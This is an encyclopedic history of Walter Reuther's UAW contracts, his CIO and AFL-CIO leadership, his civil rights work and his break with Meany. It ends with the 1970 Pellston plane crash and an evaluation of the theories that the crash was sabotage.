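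The formula's raise of one cent for each 1.14-point rise in the index suited a worker earning about $1.49. From a starting level of 169.3, 1.14 points is about two-thirds of 1 percent, and one cent is the same share of $1.49. A worker at that wage roughly kept up with prices, apart from the rounding and the delay, and someone earning less gained slightly. A toolmaker earning $2.00 needed more than 5 cents to keep up with the first increase but got the same 3 cents as everyone else. Over several years of inflation, this narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled pay, and in the mid-1950s some toolmakers tried to leave the UAW and form their own union. Reuther had built his early career on toolmakers' loyalty. The 1953 and 1955 settlements gave skilled workers extra raises to make up for some of the loss.

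Pay could also fall, but by no more than 5 cents an hour, so a drop in the index beyond 5.7 points would not reduce it further. The Communist *Daily Worker* called the contract a "wage-cutting agreement," according to Preis, who was glad to see the paper proved wrong. Workers took small cuts when prices slipped in 1949. Then the Korean War sent prices up again, and by 1952 the clause had added a net 26 cents an hour to pay, according to TIME's *Wages & Salaries*.

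The 3-cent raise due in 1949 was the first separate payment of what the contract called the annual improvement factor. This raise was meant to increase what a wage could buy, while the cost-of-living clause was meant only to preserve it. GM based the amount on the long-run growth of output per hour across American manufacturing, so unusual gains in GM's own plants in a given year did not increase the raise. Three cents was 2 percent of a $1.50 hourly wage. The raise went to 4 cents in 1950 and 5 cents in 1953. In 1955 it became 6 cents or 2.5 percent, whichever was higher, so anyone earning more than $2.40 an hour got more than 6 cents.

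### Pattern bargaining and the Treaty of Detroit

Reuther next sought pensions through pattern bargaining, in which the union took on one company at a time. A carmaker that was shut down alone lost customers to competitors that were still building cars. Once it settled, the union demanded the same terms from the others, which knew that they would lose sales in a strike and that matching the terms would put them at no disadvantage. In 1946 this method had worked against Reuther, because other companies set the pattern while the union was on strike at GM.

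Reuther first sought pensions from Ford, in 1949. Ford had offered its workers a pension plan two years earlier, and its workforce was aging. In September it agreed to pay the whole cost of a pension of $100 a month, including Social Security, for workers with 30 years' service. Chrysler would match the $100 but would not set money aside for it in advance. Reuther thought a pension without a fund was only a promise, and he called a strike that lasted 104 days. Chrysler gave in after losing about $1 billion in sales.

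GM settled without a strike a few weeks later, on May 23, 1950. It agreed to pensions of up to $125 a month including Social Security, half the cost of medical insurance for workers and their families, and a larger annual raise, and it kept the cost-of-living clause. The union agreed to a five-year term. Carmakers had been bargaining nearly every year, with a strike possible each time, and GM could now plan new models and factories around known labor terms. *Fortune* named the contract the Treaty of Detroit and judged that GM might have paid a billion dollars for peace but had got a bargain.

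The peace did not last the full five years. By 1952 the union wanted to make 21 of the 26 cents in cost-of-living pay permanent, so that a fall in prices could not take it away. GM did not have to reopen the contract before 1955, but Reuther argued that a long contract had to be a "living document" that both sides could revise when conditions changed. Meanwhile, locals struck over grievances they would normally have settled. In May 1953 GM gave way, raising base pay and increasing pensions to $137.50, according to MotorCities. The precedent hurt the union in 1979, when Chrysler needed federal loan guarantees and reopened its own contract to cancel promised raises.

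In 1967, just before inflation sped up, Reuther accepted a limit on how much the cost-of-living clause could raise wages each year. Removing the limit was one of the union's main aims when it struck GM in September 1970, four months after his death.

### Unemployment pay and automation

Reuther had wanted a guaranteed annual wage for years. Carmakers laid people off between models and whenever sales dropped, and he argued that they would schedule production more evenly if they had to pay for idle time. In June 1955 Ford agreed to something smaller, supplementary unemployment benefits, and GM followed within a week. Each company paid 5 cents into a fund for each hour an employee worked. Together with state unemployment pay, the fund brought a laid-off worker up to 65 percent of take-home pay for four weeks, then 60 percent for up to 22 more, but it paid no more than $25 a week. Workers with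 less than a year's service got nothing, although they were usually the first to be laid off. Benefits could shrink if the fund ran low, as it would in a long slump. The plan helped workers who expected to be called back much more than those whose jobs were gone for good.

Six years earlier, Norbert Wiener had warned Reuther about permanent job losses. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he predicted that factories would run almost without workers and that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years. He had refused to advise a company on such machinery. He suggested that unions either get a share of the profits from the machinery or try to have it suppressed. Reuther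 wired back that he was deeply interested and invited Wiener to Detroit once the Ford negotiations were over. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's approaches to labor never led to the joint planning he had hoped for.

Reuther never tried to stop automation, but he wanted the government to plan for it and employers to share the gains. In October 1955 he told a congressional subcommittee about an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117, and warned of mass unemployment if the country failed to plan. TIME's *Automation* set his testimony beside a speech by Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, who called such fears "just plain silly" and said that manufacturing employment had risen 73 percent in 15 years. Fairless was counting from around 1940, when millions were still out of work, which made the increase look larger, but he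 was right that the country had added jobs while it mechanized. The subcommittee largely agreed with Fairless. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) called for no broad new legislation, though it did say that industry should pay for retraining and other costs of displacement out of its savings. The mass unemployment Reuther warned of did not happen nationally. His worry was better founded for older workers in places like Detroit, where car companies were both automating plants and moving production elsewhere.

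In the best-known story about Reuther and automation, he tours a factory with Henry Ford II. Ford asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, traced the story in a message reproduced in Lighter's *Quote in the News* (2014). The earliest record he found is connected with a union conference in Detroit in November 1954, whose proceedings were published as the UAW-CIO's *Automation* (1955). Reuther said he had such a conversation in the early 1950s, but with "a company official" or "one of the management people." TIME was already calling the story a legend when it printed a version set in Ford's Cleveland engine plant, with an unnamed executive. Henry Ford II seems to be a later addition. The reply was probably Reuther's own, since he told the story himself, but nobody has found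 another witness to the conversation.

### A private welfare state?

Lichtenstein argues that the contracts of these years built a private welfare state for workers in a few strong industries. Car workers got pensions and medical insurance from their employers, while farm workers, store clerks and most people in small firms got neither. The arrangement also gave union members less reason to fight for public programs that would have covered everyone.

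Reuther's defenders reply that he had first tried to win benefits through legislation. Social Security paid a typical retiree only about $32 a month in the late 1940s. Republicans and southern Democrats could block most social legislation, and Truman's plan for national health insurance failed. Reuther could not reasonably ask a 65-year-old Ford worker to wait for a different Congress. Lichtenstein accepts much of this and treats the contracts as the result of labor's political defeat. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the union kept pushing for public programs afterward.

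Reuther planned to link company pensions to Social Security. Because Ford's $100 pension included Social Security, every increase in the public benefit reduced what Ford had to pay, and he expected employers to stop opposing increases. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by an average of 77 percent. The timing fits his argument, but Congress had other reasons to act, so it is uncertain how much the car contracts contributed. Medical insurance had no link to a public program, and once members had coverage at work, they had less to gain from a national plan.

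The weakness of company pensions became obvious in December 1963, when Studebaker closed its car plant in South Bend, Indiana. The UAW had negotiated a pension fund there, but the company was spreading its payments for workers' past service over decades, and the fund was far short when the plant closed. People who had already retired received their full pensions. About 4,000 workers between 40 and 59, many with decades of service, got roughly 15 percent of the pensions they had earned. Reuther had understood the danger and had struck Chrysler for 104 days over pension funding, but a union contract could not make a failing company finish paying. Congress set minimum funding rules and created federal pension insurance in 1974.

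Critics to Reuther's left argued instead that he had traded control of the shop floor for money. *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* makes a milder version of this argument, that the union had once sought a voice in production and investment but after 1948 bargained only over wages and benefits. GM's contract left products, plant locations and production methods to management. A worker with a complaint about the pace of the line was supposed to file a grievance and keep working. In June 1955, as Reuther announced the new GM terms, thousands of GM workers walked out over local conditions that the settlement had not fixed.

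"Sold" is too strong a word for prices and investment, because the union had never controlled either, and GM had beaten it on prices in a 113-day strike. The complaint is stronger when applied to the pace of work. The UAW kept the right to strike during a contract over production standards, meaning how much work a person had to do in an hour, and in 1964 Reuther led a national strike at GM largely over working conditions. But a local needed approval from union headquarters in Detroit before it could strike legally, and by the time approval came, its members had usually been working at the foreman's pace for weeks.

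## The CIO, the merger with the AFL, and Reuther's last years, 1949–1970

Auto contracts covered only the people who worked under them, so Reuther needed the wider labor movement to change laws or to reach workers in industries without unions. He led the CIO for three years, took it into a merger with the AFL, and then spent more than a decade at odds with George Meany, the merged federation's president.

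### The expulsions and the CIO presidency

The CIO expelled eleven Communist-led unions, with roughly 900,000 members, in 1949 and 1950. Philip Murray was still president of the CIO then, although some accounts credit Reuther with driving the unions out as president. Murray had put up with Communist union officers for years, but he turned against them after they opposed the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and backed Henry Wallace's third-party campaign against Truman in 1948.

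As a CIO vice president, Reuther argued for the expulsions at the 1949 convention, and UAW organizers tried to recruit members of the farm equipment and electrical unions. His defeat of his opponents within the UAW in 1947 probably mattered more, because it let Murray act without splitting the CIO's largest affiliate. The expulsions hurt the CIO. Two electrical unions spent years fighting over the same plants while General Electric bargained with both, and the CIO lost some of the unions most active in organizing Black and Mexican American workers.

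Murray died on November 9, 1952, five days after Dwight Eisenhower's election ended twenty years of Democratic presidents. According to Hall (1952), in *Politics of the CIO Convention*, it would have been unthinkable for Reuther to run against Murray. Union leaders failed to agree privately on a successor and took the fight to the convention floor in Atlantic City. The Steelworkers, Murray's own union, put up Allan Haywood, the CIO's 64-year-old executive vice president. TIME's *New Boss of the C.I.O* reported that more unions backed Haywood than Reuther.

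Each union's vote depended on how many members it claimed, and the UAW had about a million. On December 4, 1952, Reuther won the CIO presidency by 3,079,181 votes to 2,613,103, as The Daily Collegian's *Reuther Named CIO President* (1952) reported the next day. He received 54 percent of the vote, and his margin of 466,078 was less than half of what the UAW alone could cast. The CIO sold excerpts from his acceptance speech as a ten-cent pamphlet, Reuther's *We Shall March Together*, but a good part of the federation was reluctant to follow him. A year later TIME described rumors that the Steelworkers' president, David McDonald, was preparing to join forces with the Teamsters and John L. Lewis's mine workers. If McDonald had left, the CIO would have lost its second-largest union.

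### How the two federations merged

The AFL had about ten million members by then and the CIO about five million. The AFL's president, William Green, had died twelve days after Murray, and George Meany, a former plumber, took his place. *Meany and Reuther Lead AFL, CIO* treats the change of leaders as one reason a merger became possible. Neither Meany nor Reuther had led the fight of 1935, and the old argument mattered much less now that several AFL unions organized whole factories, as CIO unions did.

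Before merging, the AFL and CIO had to stop taking each other's members. In a raid, one union asked the Labor Board for an election in a plant where another already represented the workers. A joint committee studied two years of raids involving more than 350,000 workers and found that one side had come out ahead by only about 8,000. Both sides had spent a great deal of money on the raids. In June 1954 most CIO unions and many AFL unions signed an agreement not to raid one another, with an outside umpire to settle disputes. It bound only the unions that signed. That December the CIO reelected Reuther without opposition and, according to TIME, quickly passed his resolution praising the committee that was working on unity.

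AFL and CIO negotiators agreed on merger terms in February 1955. Every union would keep its existing members and jurisdiction, so nobody had to decide whether electricians in a car plant belonged in an electricians' union or the auto workers' union. The new constitution recognized craft and industrial unions as equally legitimate. It also set up an Industrial Union Department, with its own dues and staff, open to both CIO unions and AFL unions with factory members.

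The merger's terms on corruption were stronger than those on race. The executive council could suspend a union that racketeers or Communists controlled, and in 1957 the federation used its new powers to expel the Teamsters. The constitution also committed the AFL-CIO to equal benefits for all workers and provided for a civil rights committee, but it gave the federation no comparable way to punish a union that excluded Black workers. Within two years the AFL-CIO had admitted railroad unions that still excluded them. Mike Quill of the Transport Workers, a CIO union, opposed the merger because he thought it had not dealt with raiding, racketeering or racial discrimination, and he was largely right about discrimination.

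The merged federation held its first convention in New York on December 5, 1955. The delegates elected Meany president. The Nevada Appeal reported that the two sides had agreed on this in advance. The AFL had twice as many members as the CIO, so it could insist on the presidency, and it also got the secretary-treasurer's job. Reuther became a vice president and head of the Industrial Union Department, and one of his UAW colleagues became the federation's director of organizing.

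The merger gave Meany the presidency and ended the AFL's most serious competition. Reuther got protection for industrial unions, a written stand against corruption, and a way out of leading a federation that might have broken up under him. He may also have expected to succeed Meany, who was 61 when Reuther was 48. If so, he misjudged badly, because Meany kept the job until 1979.

### Civil rights and the Democratic Party

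Reuther supported the civil rights movement early and helped fund it. He advised the Congress of Racial Equality and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and in 1957 he urged UAW locals to support Martin Luther King Jr.'s Prayer Pilgrimage to Washington, according to the King Institute. In 1963 the UAW and other unions raised $160,000 in bail for demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama.

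In the summer of 1963, Reuther tried to get the AFL-CIO to endorse the March on Washington. The executive council would only express sympathy and leave each union to decide for itself. Reuther said the statement was so anemic that it would need a blood transfusion to reach the mimeograph machine. George Meany, the AFL-CIO's president, was cautious because he worried about disorder at the march, not because he opposed civil rights laws. The AFL-CIO lobbied hard for the ban on job discrimination that Congress passed in 1964, which applied to unions as well as employers.

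The UAW helped pay for the sound system at the Lincoln Memorial and sent busloads of members and thousands of printed signs. On August 28, Reuther spoke from the memorial's steps, a little before King, and argued that the United States could not preach democracy abroad until it practiced it at home. In Detroit that November, Malcolm X criticized allies like Reuther, saying that the white groups behind President Kennedy, including labor, had joined the march to take it over and had made it harmless.

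That complaint is hard to sustain about the march, which Black organizers planned and ran, but it fits what Reuther did a year later much better. Mississippi kept nearly all its Black citizens from voting and sent an all-white delegation to the 1964 Democratic convention. Black activists and some white supporters had founded the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, which held open meetings, chose its own delegates, and asked the convention to seat them in place of the official ones. Lyndon Johnson, now president, feared that if it did, southern delegations would walk out and white voters elsewhere would follow them to the Republicans.

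Reuther was in contract talks in Detroit when Johnson asked for his help, and he flew to Atlantic City overnight. He pressed the Freedom Democrats to accept two seats, for delegates whom Johnson's people had picked, and a promise that the party would bar discriminatory delegations in 1968. The Freedom Democrats' lawyer, Joseph Rauh, was also the UAW's lawyer in Washington. By several participants' accounts, Reuther threatened to end that work and reminded King how much the union's money had meant to him. Some of the Freedom Democrats' leaders were still meeting with Reuther and Hubert Humphrey when they learned from television that the convention's committee had already approved the deal.

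The Freedom Democrats turned down the offer. Fannie Lou Hamer, a sharecropper who had told the committee how police had her beaten in jail, said they had not come all that way for two seats. Nearly all the official Mississippi delegates left anyway, because they would not pledge to support Johnson.

Reuther could point to the promise, which the party kept in 1968 when its convention seated an integrated delegation from Mississippi and turned the official one away. He also thought that a Republican victory would be far worse for Black southerners than a bad compromise. But Johnson won 61 percent of the vote, so he could have risked more of a fight than he or Reuther believed in August. Many young organizers concluded from Atlantic City that white liberals would stop supporting them once it required sacrifice.

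Reuther marched at Selma in 1965. In April 1968, four days after King's murder, he marched in Memphis with Coretta Scott King and gave the city's striking sanitation workers $50,000, the largest donation from any outside source.

### Vietnam

Reuther's loyalty to Johnson also shaped what he said about the Vietnam War. Emil Mazey, the UAW's secretary-treasurer, opposed it openly, and Victor Reuther was against it too. Walter called for negotiations but would not break with the president, whose help he wanted on housing, medical care and poverty. He thought he could do more by working with the White House than by protesting against it, though there is little evidence that he changed any decision on Vietnam.

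Reuther came out clearly against the Vietnam War after Richard Nixon took office in 1969. He had not criticized the policy so bluntly under a Democratic president, though it had been failing for some time. According to CovertAction Magazine, he cabled the White House the day before he died to condemn "the bankruptcy of our policy of force and violence in Vietnam." Nixon had by then sent troops into Cambodia, and National Guardsmen had shot students at Kent State University.

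### Black workers and the UAW

Black members had reason to doubt that the UAW practiced in the car plants the racial equality Reuther advocated in Washington. Around 1960 Chrysler had about two dozen Black workers among more than 7,000 skilled employees in Detroit. Workers usually entered the skilled trades through apprenticeships, which the union helped run. White toolmakers and electricians guarded admission closely, and toolmaking, the trade in which Reuther had started, was one of the hardest for a Black worker to enter. Reuther was wary of confronting the white tradesmen because some had already tried to leave the UAW over pay.

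Black members had also long asked for a seat on the union's executive board. In the 1940s Reuther called a reserved seat "racism in reverse," and at the 1959 convention he opposed a Black candidate for the board. The Trade Union Leadership Council, which Black UAW officials had founded in 1957, kept pressing for a seat. In 1962, 27 years after the union's founding, the convention elected Nelson Jack Edwards as the board's first Black member.

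By the late 1960s younger workers were less patient. In May 1968 Black and white workers walked out over the speed of the line at Dodge Main, a Chrysler plant in Hamtramck, an enclave within Detroit. Chrysler punished Black strikers more heavily than white strikers, and some of the Black strikers formed the Dodge Revolutionary Union Movement, or DRUM. Most of the plant's workers were Black, but by DRUM's count 95 percent of foremen and 90 percent of skilled workers were white. DRUM accused the UAW of helping Chrysler keep things that way, and said "UAW" stood for "U Ain't White." In July DRUM pickets kept about 3,000 workers out for several days without the UAW's approval.

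DRUM then ran a candidate for a minor post in the local, who finished first in a crowded field that fall but lost the runoff. DRUM blamed police harassment and the votes of retired members, most of them white. Similar groups appeared at other plants and in 1969 joined in the League of Revolutionary Black Workers. Glaberman's *Black cats, white cats, wildcats*, an account of the League that libcom put online in 2005, places it in a longer history in which Detroit's workers had gone "from democratic union to bureaucratic union." Glaberman, a former car worker, was a Marxist critic of the UAW's leaders, but plenty of white workers would have agreed with him that the union dealt with grievances slowly.

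The union fought the movement but also gave some ground. In March 1969 its leaders wrote to members across the Detroit area, condemning DRUM's methods as violent and racially divisive and warning that the union would not protect anyone who took part in DRUM's strikes. Mazey called the militants a greater danger than the Communists of the 1930s. DRUM's language about white workers and older Black officials made allies hard to find, and the group never won over most Black UAW members. Meanwhile, more Black candidates won local offices with the leadership's support, and in 1968 Marcellus Ivory became the UAW's first Black regional director. The skilled trades changed more slowly. The UAW had a better record on race than most unions in the AFL-CIO, but Black assembly workers at plants like Dodge Main still faced barriers to becoming electricians.

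### The break with Meany

Reuther had expected the merger to start a great organizing drive. Instead, the share of American workers in unions fell, and most workers in the South, in offices and on farms remained non-union. He blamed Meany for complacency. Meany thought organizing was mainly the job of the individual unions, and he could fairly question what the Industrial Union Department had achieved under Reuther.

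Reuther and Meany disagreed more bitterly over foreign policy. Both were anti-Communists, but Meany wanted no dealings with Communist governments and distrusted neutral ones. In 1955 he called India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, an ally of Communism, and Reuther went to India the next year to repair the damage. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited the United States in 1959, Meany refused to meet him, while Reuther argued with him over dinner.

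Jay Lovestone, a former Communist leader who had become a fierce opponent of the party, ran much of the AFL-CIO's work abroad and worked with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In 1966 Victor Reuther told a reporter that the CIA was involved in the federation's foreign operations. Meany called this a "damned lie," but Victor was right. In 1967, however, a former CIA official, Thomas Braden, revealed that in the early 1950s he had given Walter $50,000 for anti-Communist unions in West Germany, and that Victor had spent it. This was awkward for Victor, who had accused Meany's staff of taking CIA money. He acknowledged the payment but said he had refused to become a regular channel for more.

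In February 1967 Reuther resigned from the AFL-CIO's executive council. A year later the UAW demanded a special convention to consider its program of reforms. Meany agreed to call one if the UAW promised to attend and to accept whatever the delegates decided. Reuther, who would have lost the vote, refused. The UAW stopped paying its dues, about $1 million a year, and in May 1968 the AFL-CIO suspended it for nonpayment. The UAW left the federation on July 1.

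His criticisms of the federation had substance, but he had little support for leaving. None of the big industrial unions from the CIO followed him, even where their leaders agreed with him about Meany. Some of these leaders thought the quarrel was really about Meany's refusal to retire. Reuther had also taken the UAW out of the only body where he could later have built a majority against Meany.

The UAW's new partner was the Teamsters, the country's largest union. Reuther had supported the AFL-CIO's decision to expel the Teamsters for corruption, and their president, Jimmy Hoffa, was now in federal prison. The two unions together had well over three million members. In 1969 they formally launched the Alliance for Labor Action, with monthly dues of 10 cents a member, or roughly $4 million a year. Reuther wanted it to organize workers whom other unions ignored, and to set up "community unions"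 through which poor people could bargain with landlords and city agencies as workers did with employers.

The Chemical Workers joined the alliance, and the AFL-CIO expelled them for it. The alliance's main organizing drive, in Atlanta, brought in a few thousand members, far too few to justify the money spent or meet Reuther's hopes. The alliance also paid for some community projects in poor neighborhoods. After Reuther's death, the long GM strike of 1970 emptied the UAW's treasury, and the union could no longer pay its share. The alliance closed in early 1972, and the UAW rejoined the AFL-CIO in 1981, after Meany died.

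### The crash near Pellston

On the evening of May 9, 1970, Reuther and his wife, May, left Detroit in a chartered Learjet to inspect an education center that the UAW was building at Black Lake, in northern Michigan. The center's architect, Oskar Stonorov, and a bodyguard, William Wolfman, flew with them. The plane crashed in the woods southwest of the airport near Pellston, killing all six people aboard, including the two pilots. Gray (1970), in *Walter Reuther Killed in Jet Crash*, reported that the plane had come out of scattered clouds at 400 feet and clipped a treetop.

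The pilot, George Evans, had more than 2,000 hours in Learjets and had landed at Pellston six times, but never at night. *Union man killed in Pellston plane crash* (Wiles, 2015) reconstructs the approach from the National Transportation Safety Board's report and the union's files. Landing straight ahead on runway 23 would have meant a strong tailwind, so Evans chose to circle and land from the opposite direction, on runway 5. The ground on that side was hilly, wooded and almost completely dark, and the runway had no approach lights. The company trained its pilots to stay at least 300 feet above any obstacle while circling. The plane hit the top of an elm, branches choked both engines, and it came down about half a mile farther.

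The captain's altimeter survived the fire. An altimeter shows a plane's height by measuring air pressure, and a small error in its mechanism can throw the reading off by hundreds of feet. Investigators took it apart and found incorrect pivots, an incorrect pin, an off-center bearing jewel, one missing end stone (a tiny bearing cap) and another that was upside down. They found no other fault in the plane that predated the crash.

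The board adopted its report that December. Its statement of probable cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, lists visual illusions first. With almost no lights below him, Evans thought he was higher than he was. The board also found "a strong possibility of an erroneously high indication on his altimeter," which would have made the illusion more convincing.

CovertAction Magazine sets out the case for murder, drawing on a 1995 article by Michael Parenti and Peggy Noton and a 2025 book by Rob McKenzie, a former UAW local president. They argue that someone tampered with the altimeter, and McKenzie suspects people connected with the CIA. The magazine attributes the illusions to the defective altimeter, while the board attributed them to the darkness and treated the altimeter as making them more convincing. McKenzie's own figures fit the board's version. He puts the altimeter's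 error at 225 to 250 feet, so a pilot who believed he was 300 feet above the trees would still have cleared them by at least 50 feet.

The board's report supports the claim that the altimeter contained wrong and badly fitted parts and probably read too high. It does not support the claim that anyone did this on purpose, or establish who assembled the instrument that way or when. To go further, McKenzie relies on testimony from later lawsuits, including evidence of a missing screw and drilled-out threads. Those details are odd, but a careless repair could explain them as well as sabotage could.

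Sabotage would also have been difficult. The same jet had flown the singer Glen Campbell to Detroit earlier that evening, and it was on the ground for only about 20 minutes where Reuther boarded. Nobody could have rebuilt an altimeter in that time, though someone might have swapped one. A saboteur would also have had to know which of the company's planes Reuther would get, and an altimeter error was likely to be fatal only on a low approach in bad visibility. Stephen Schlossberg, the UAW's lawyer, made some of these points in a memo on May 27 and advised against a private investigation. He was too certain in ruling out tampering on the ground, since he was writing months before the board finished its work.

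Victor Reuther never accepted that the plane crash that killed his brother Walter was an accident. His suspicion is understandable, because gunmen had shot Walter in 1948 and Victor a year later, and the police had solved neither case. The brothers had also survived a hard landing near Washington in October 1968, in another Learjet from the same charter company, and investigators blamed a faulty altimeter both times. Two bad altimeters in one company's planes could suggest a plot, but poor maintenance is the simpler explanation. Walter's estate and others sued over the rebuilt altimeter and settled out of court. The settlement proves little about sabotage, because a family can collect damages only from defendants it can identify. Sasha Reuther, a member of the family who made a film about the brothers, told Northern Express (2025) that he wished officials had investigated more thoroughly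 but was inclined to think the crash was an accident.

On May 22 the UAW's executive board chose Leonard Woodcock, the head of its GM department, as president. He had beaten Douglas Fraser, who ran the Chrysler department, by one vote in an informal poll. He had less than four months to prepare for the contract deadline at GM.
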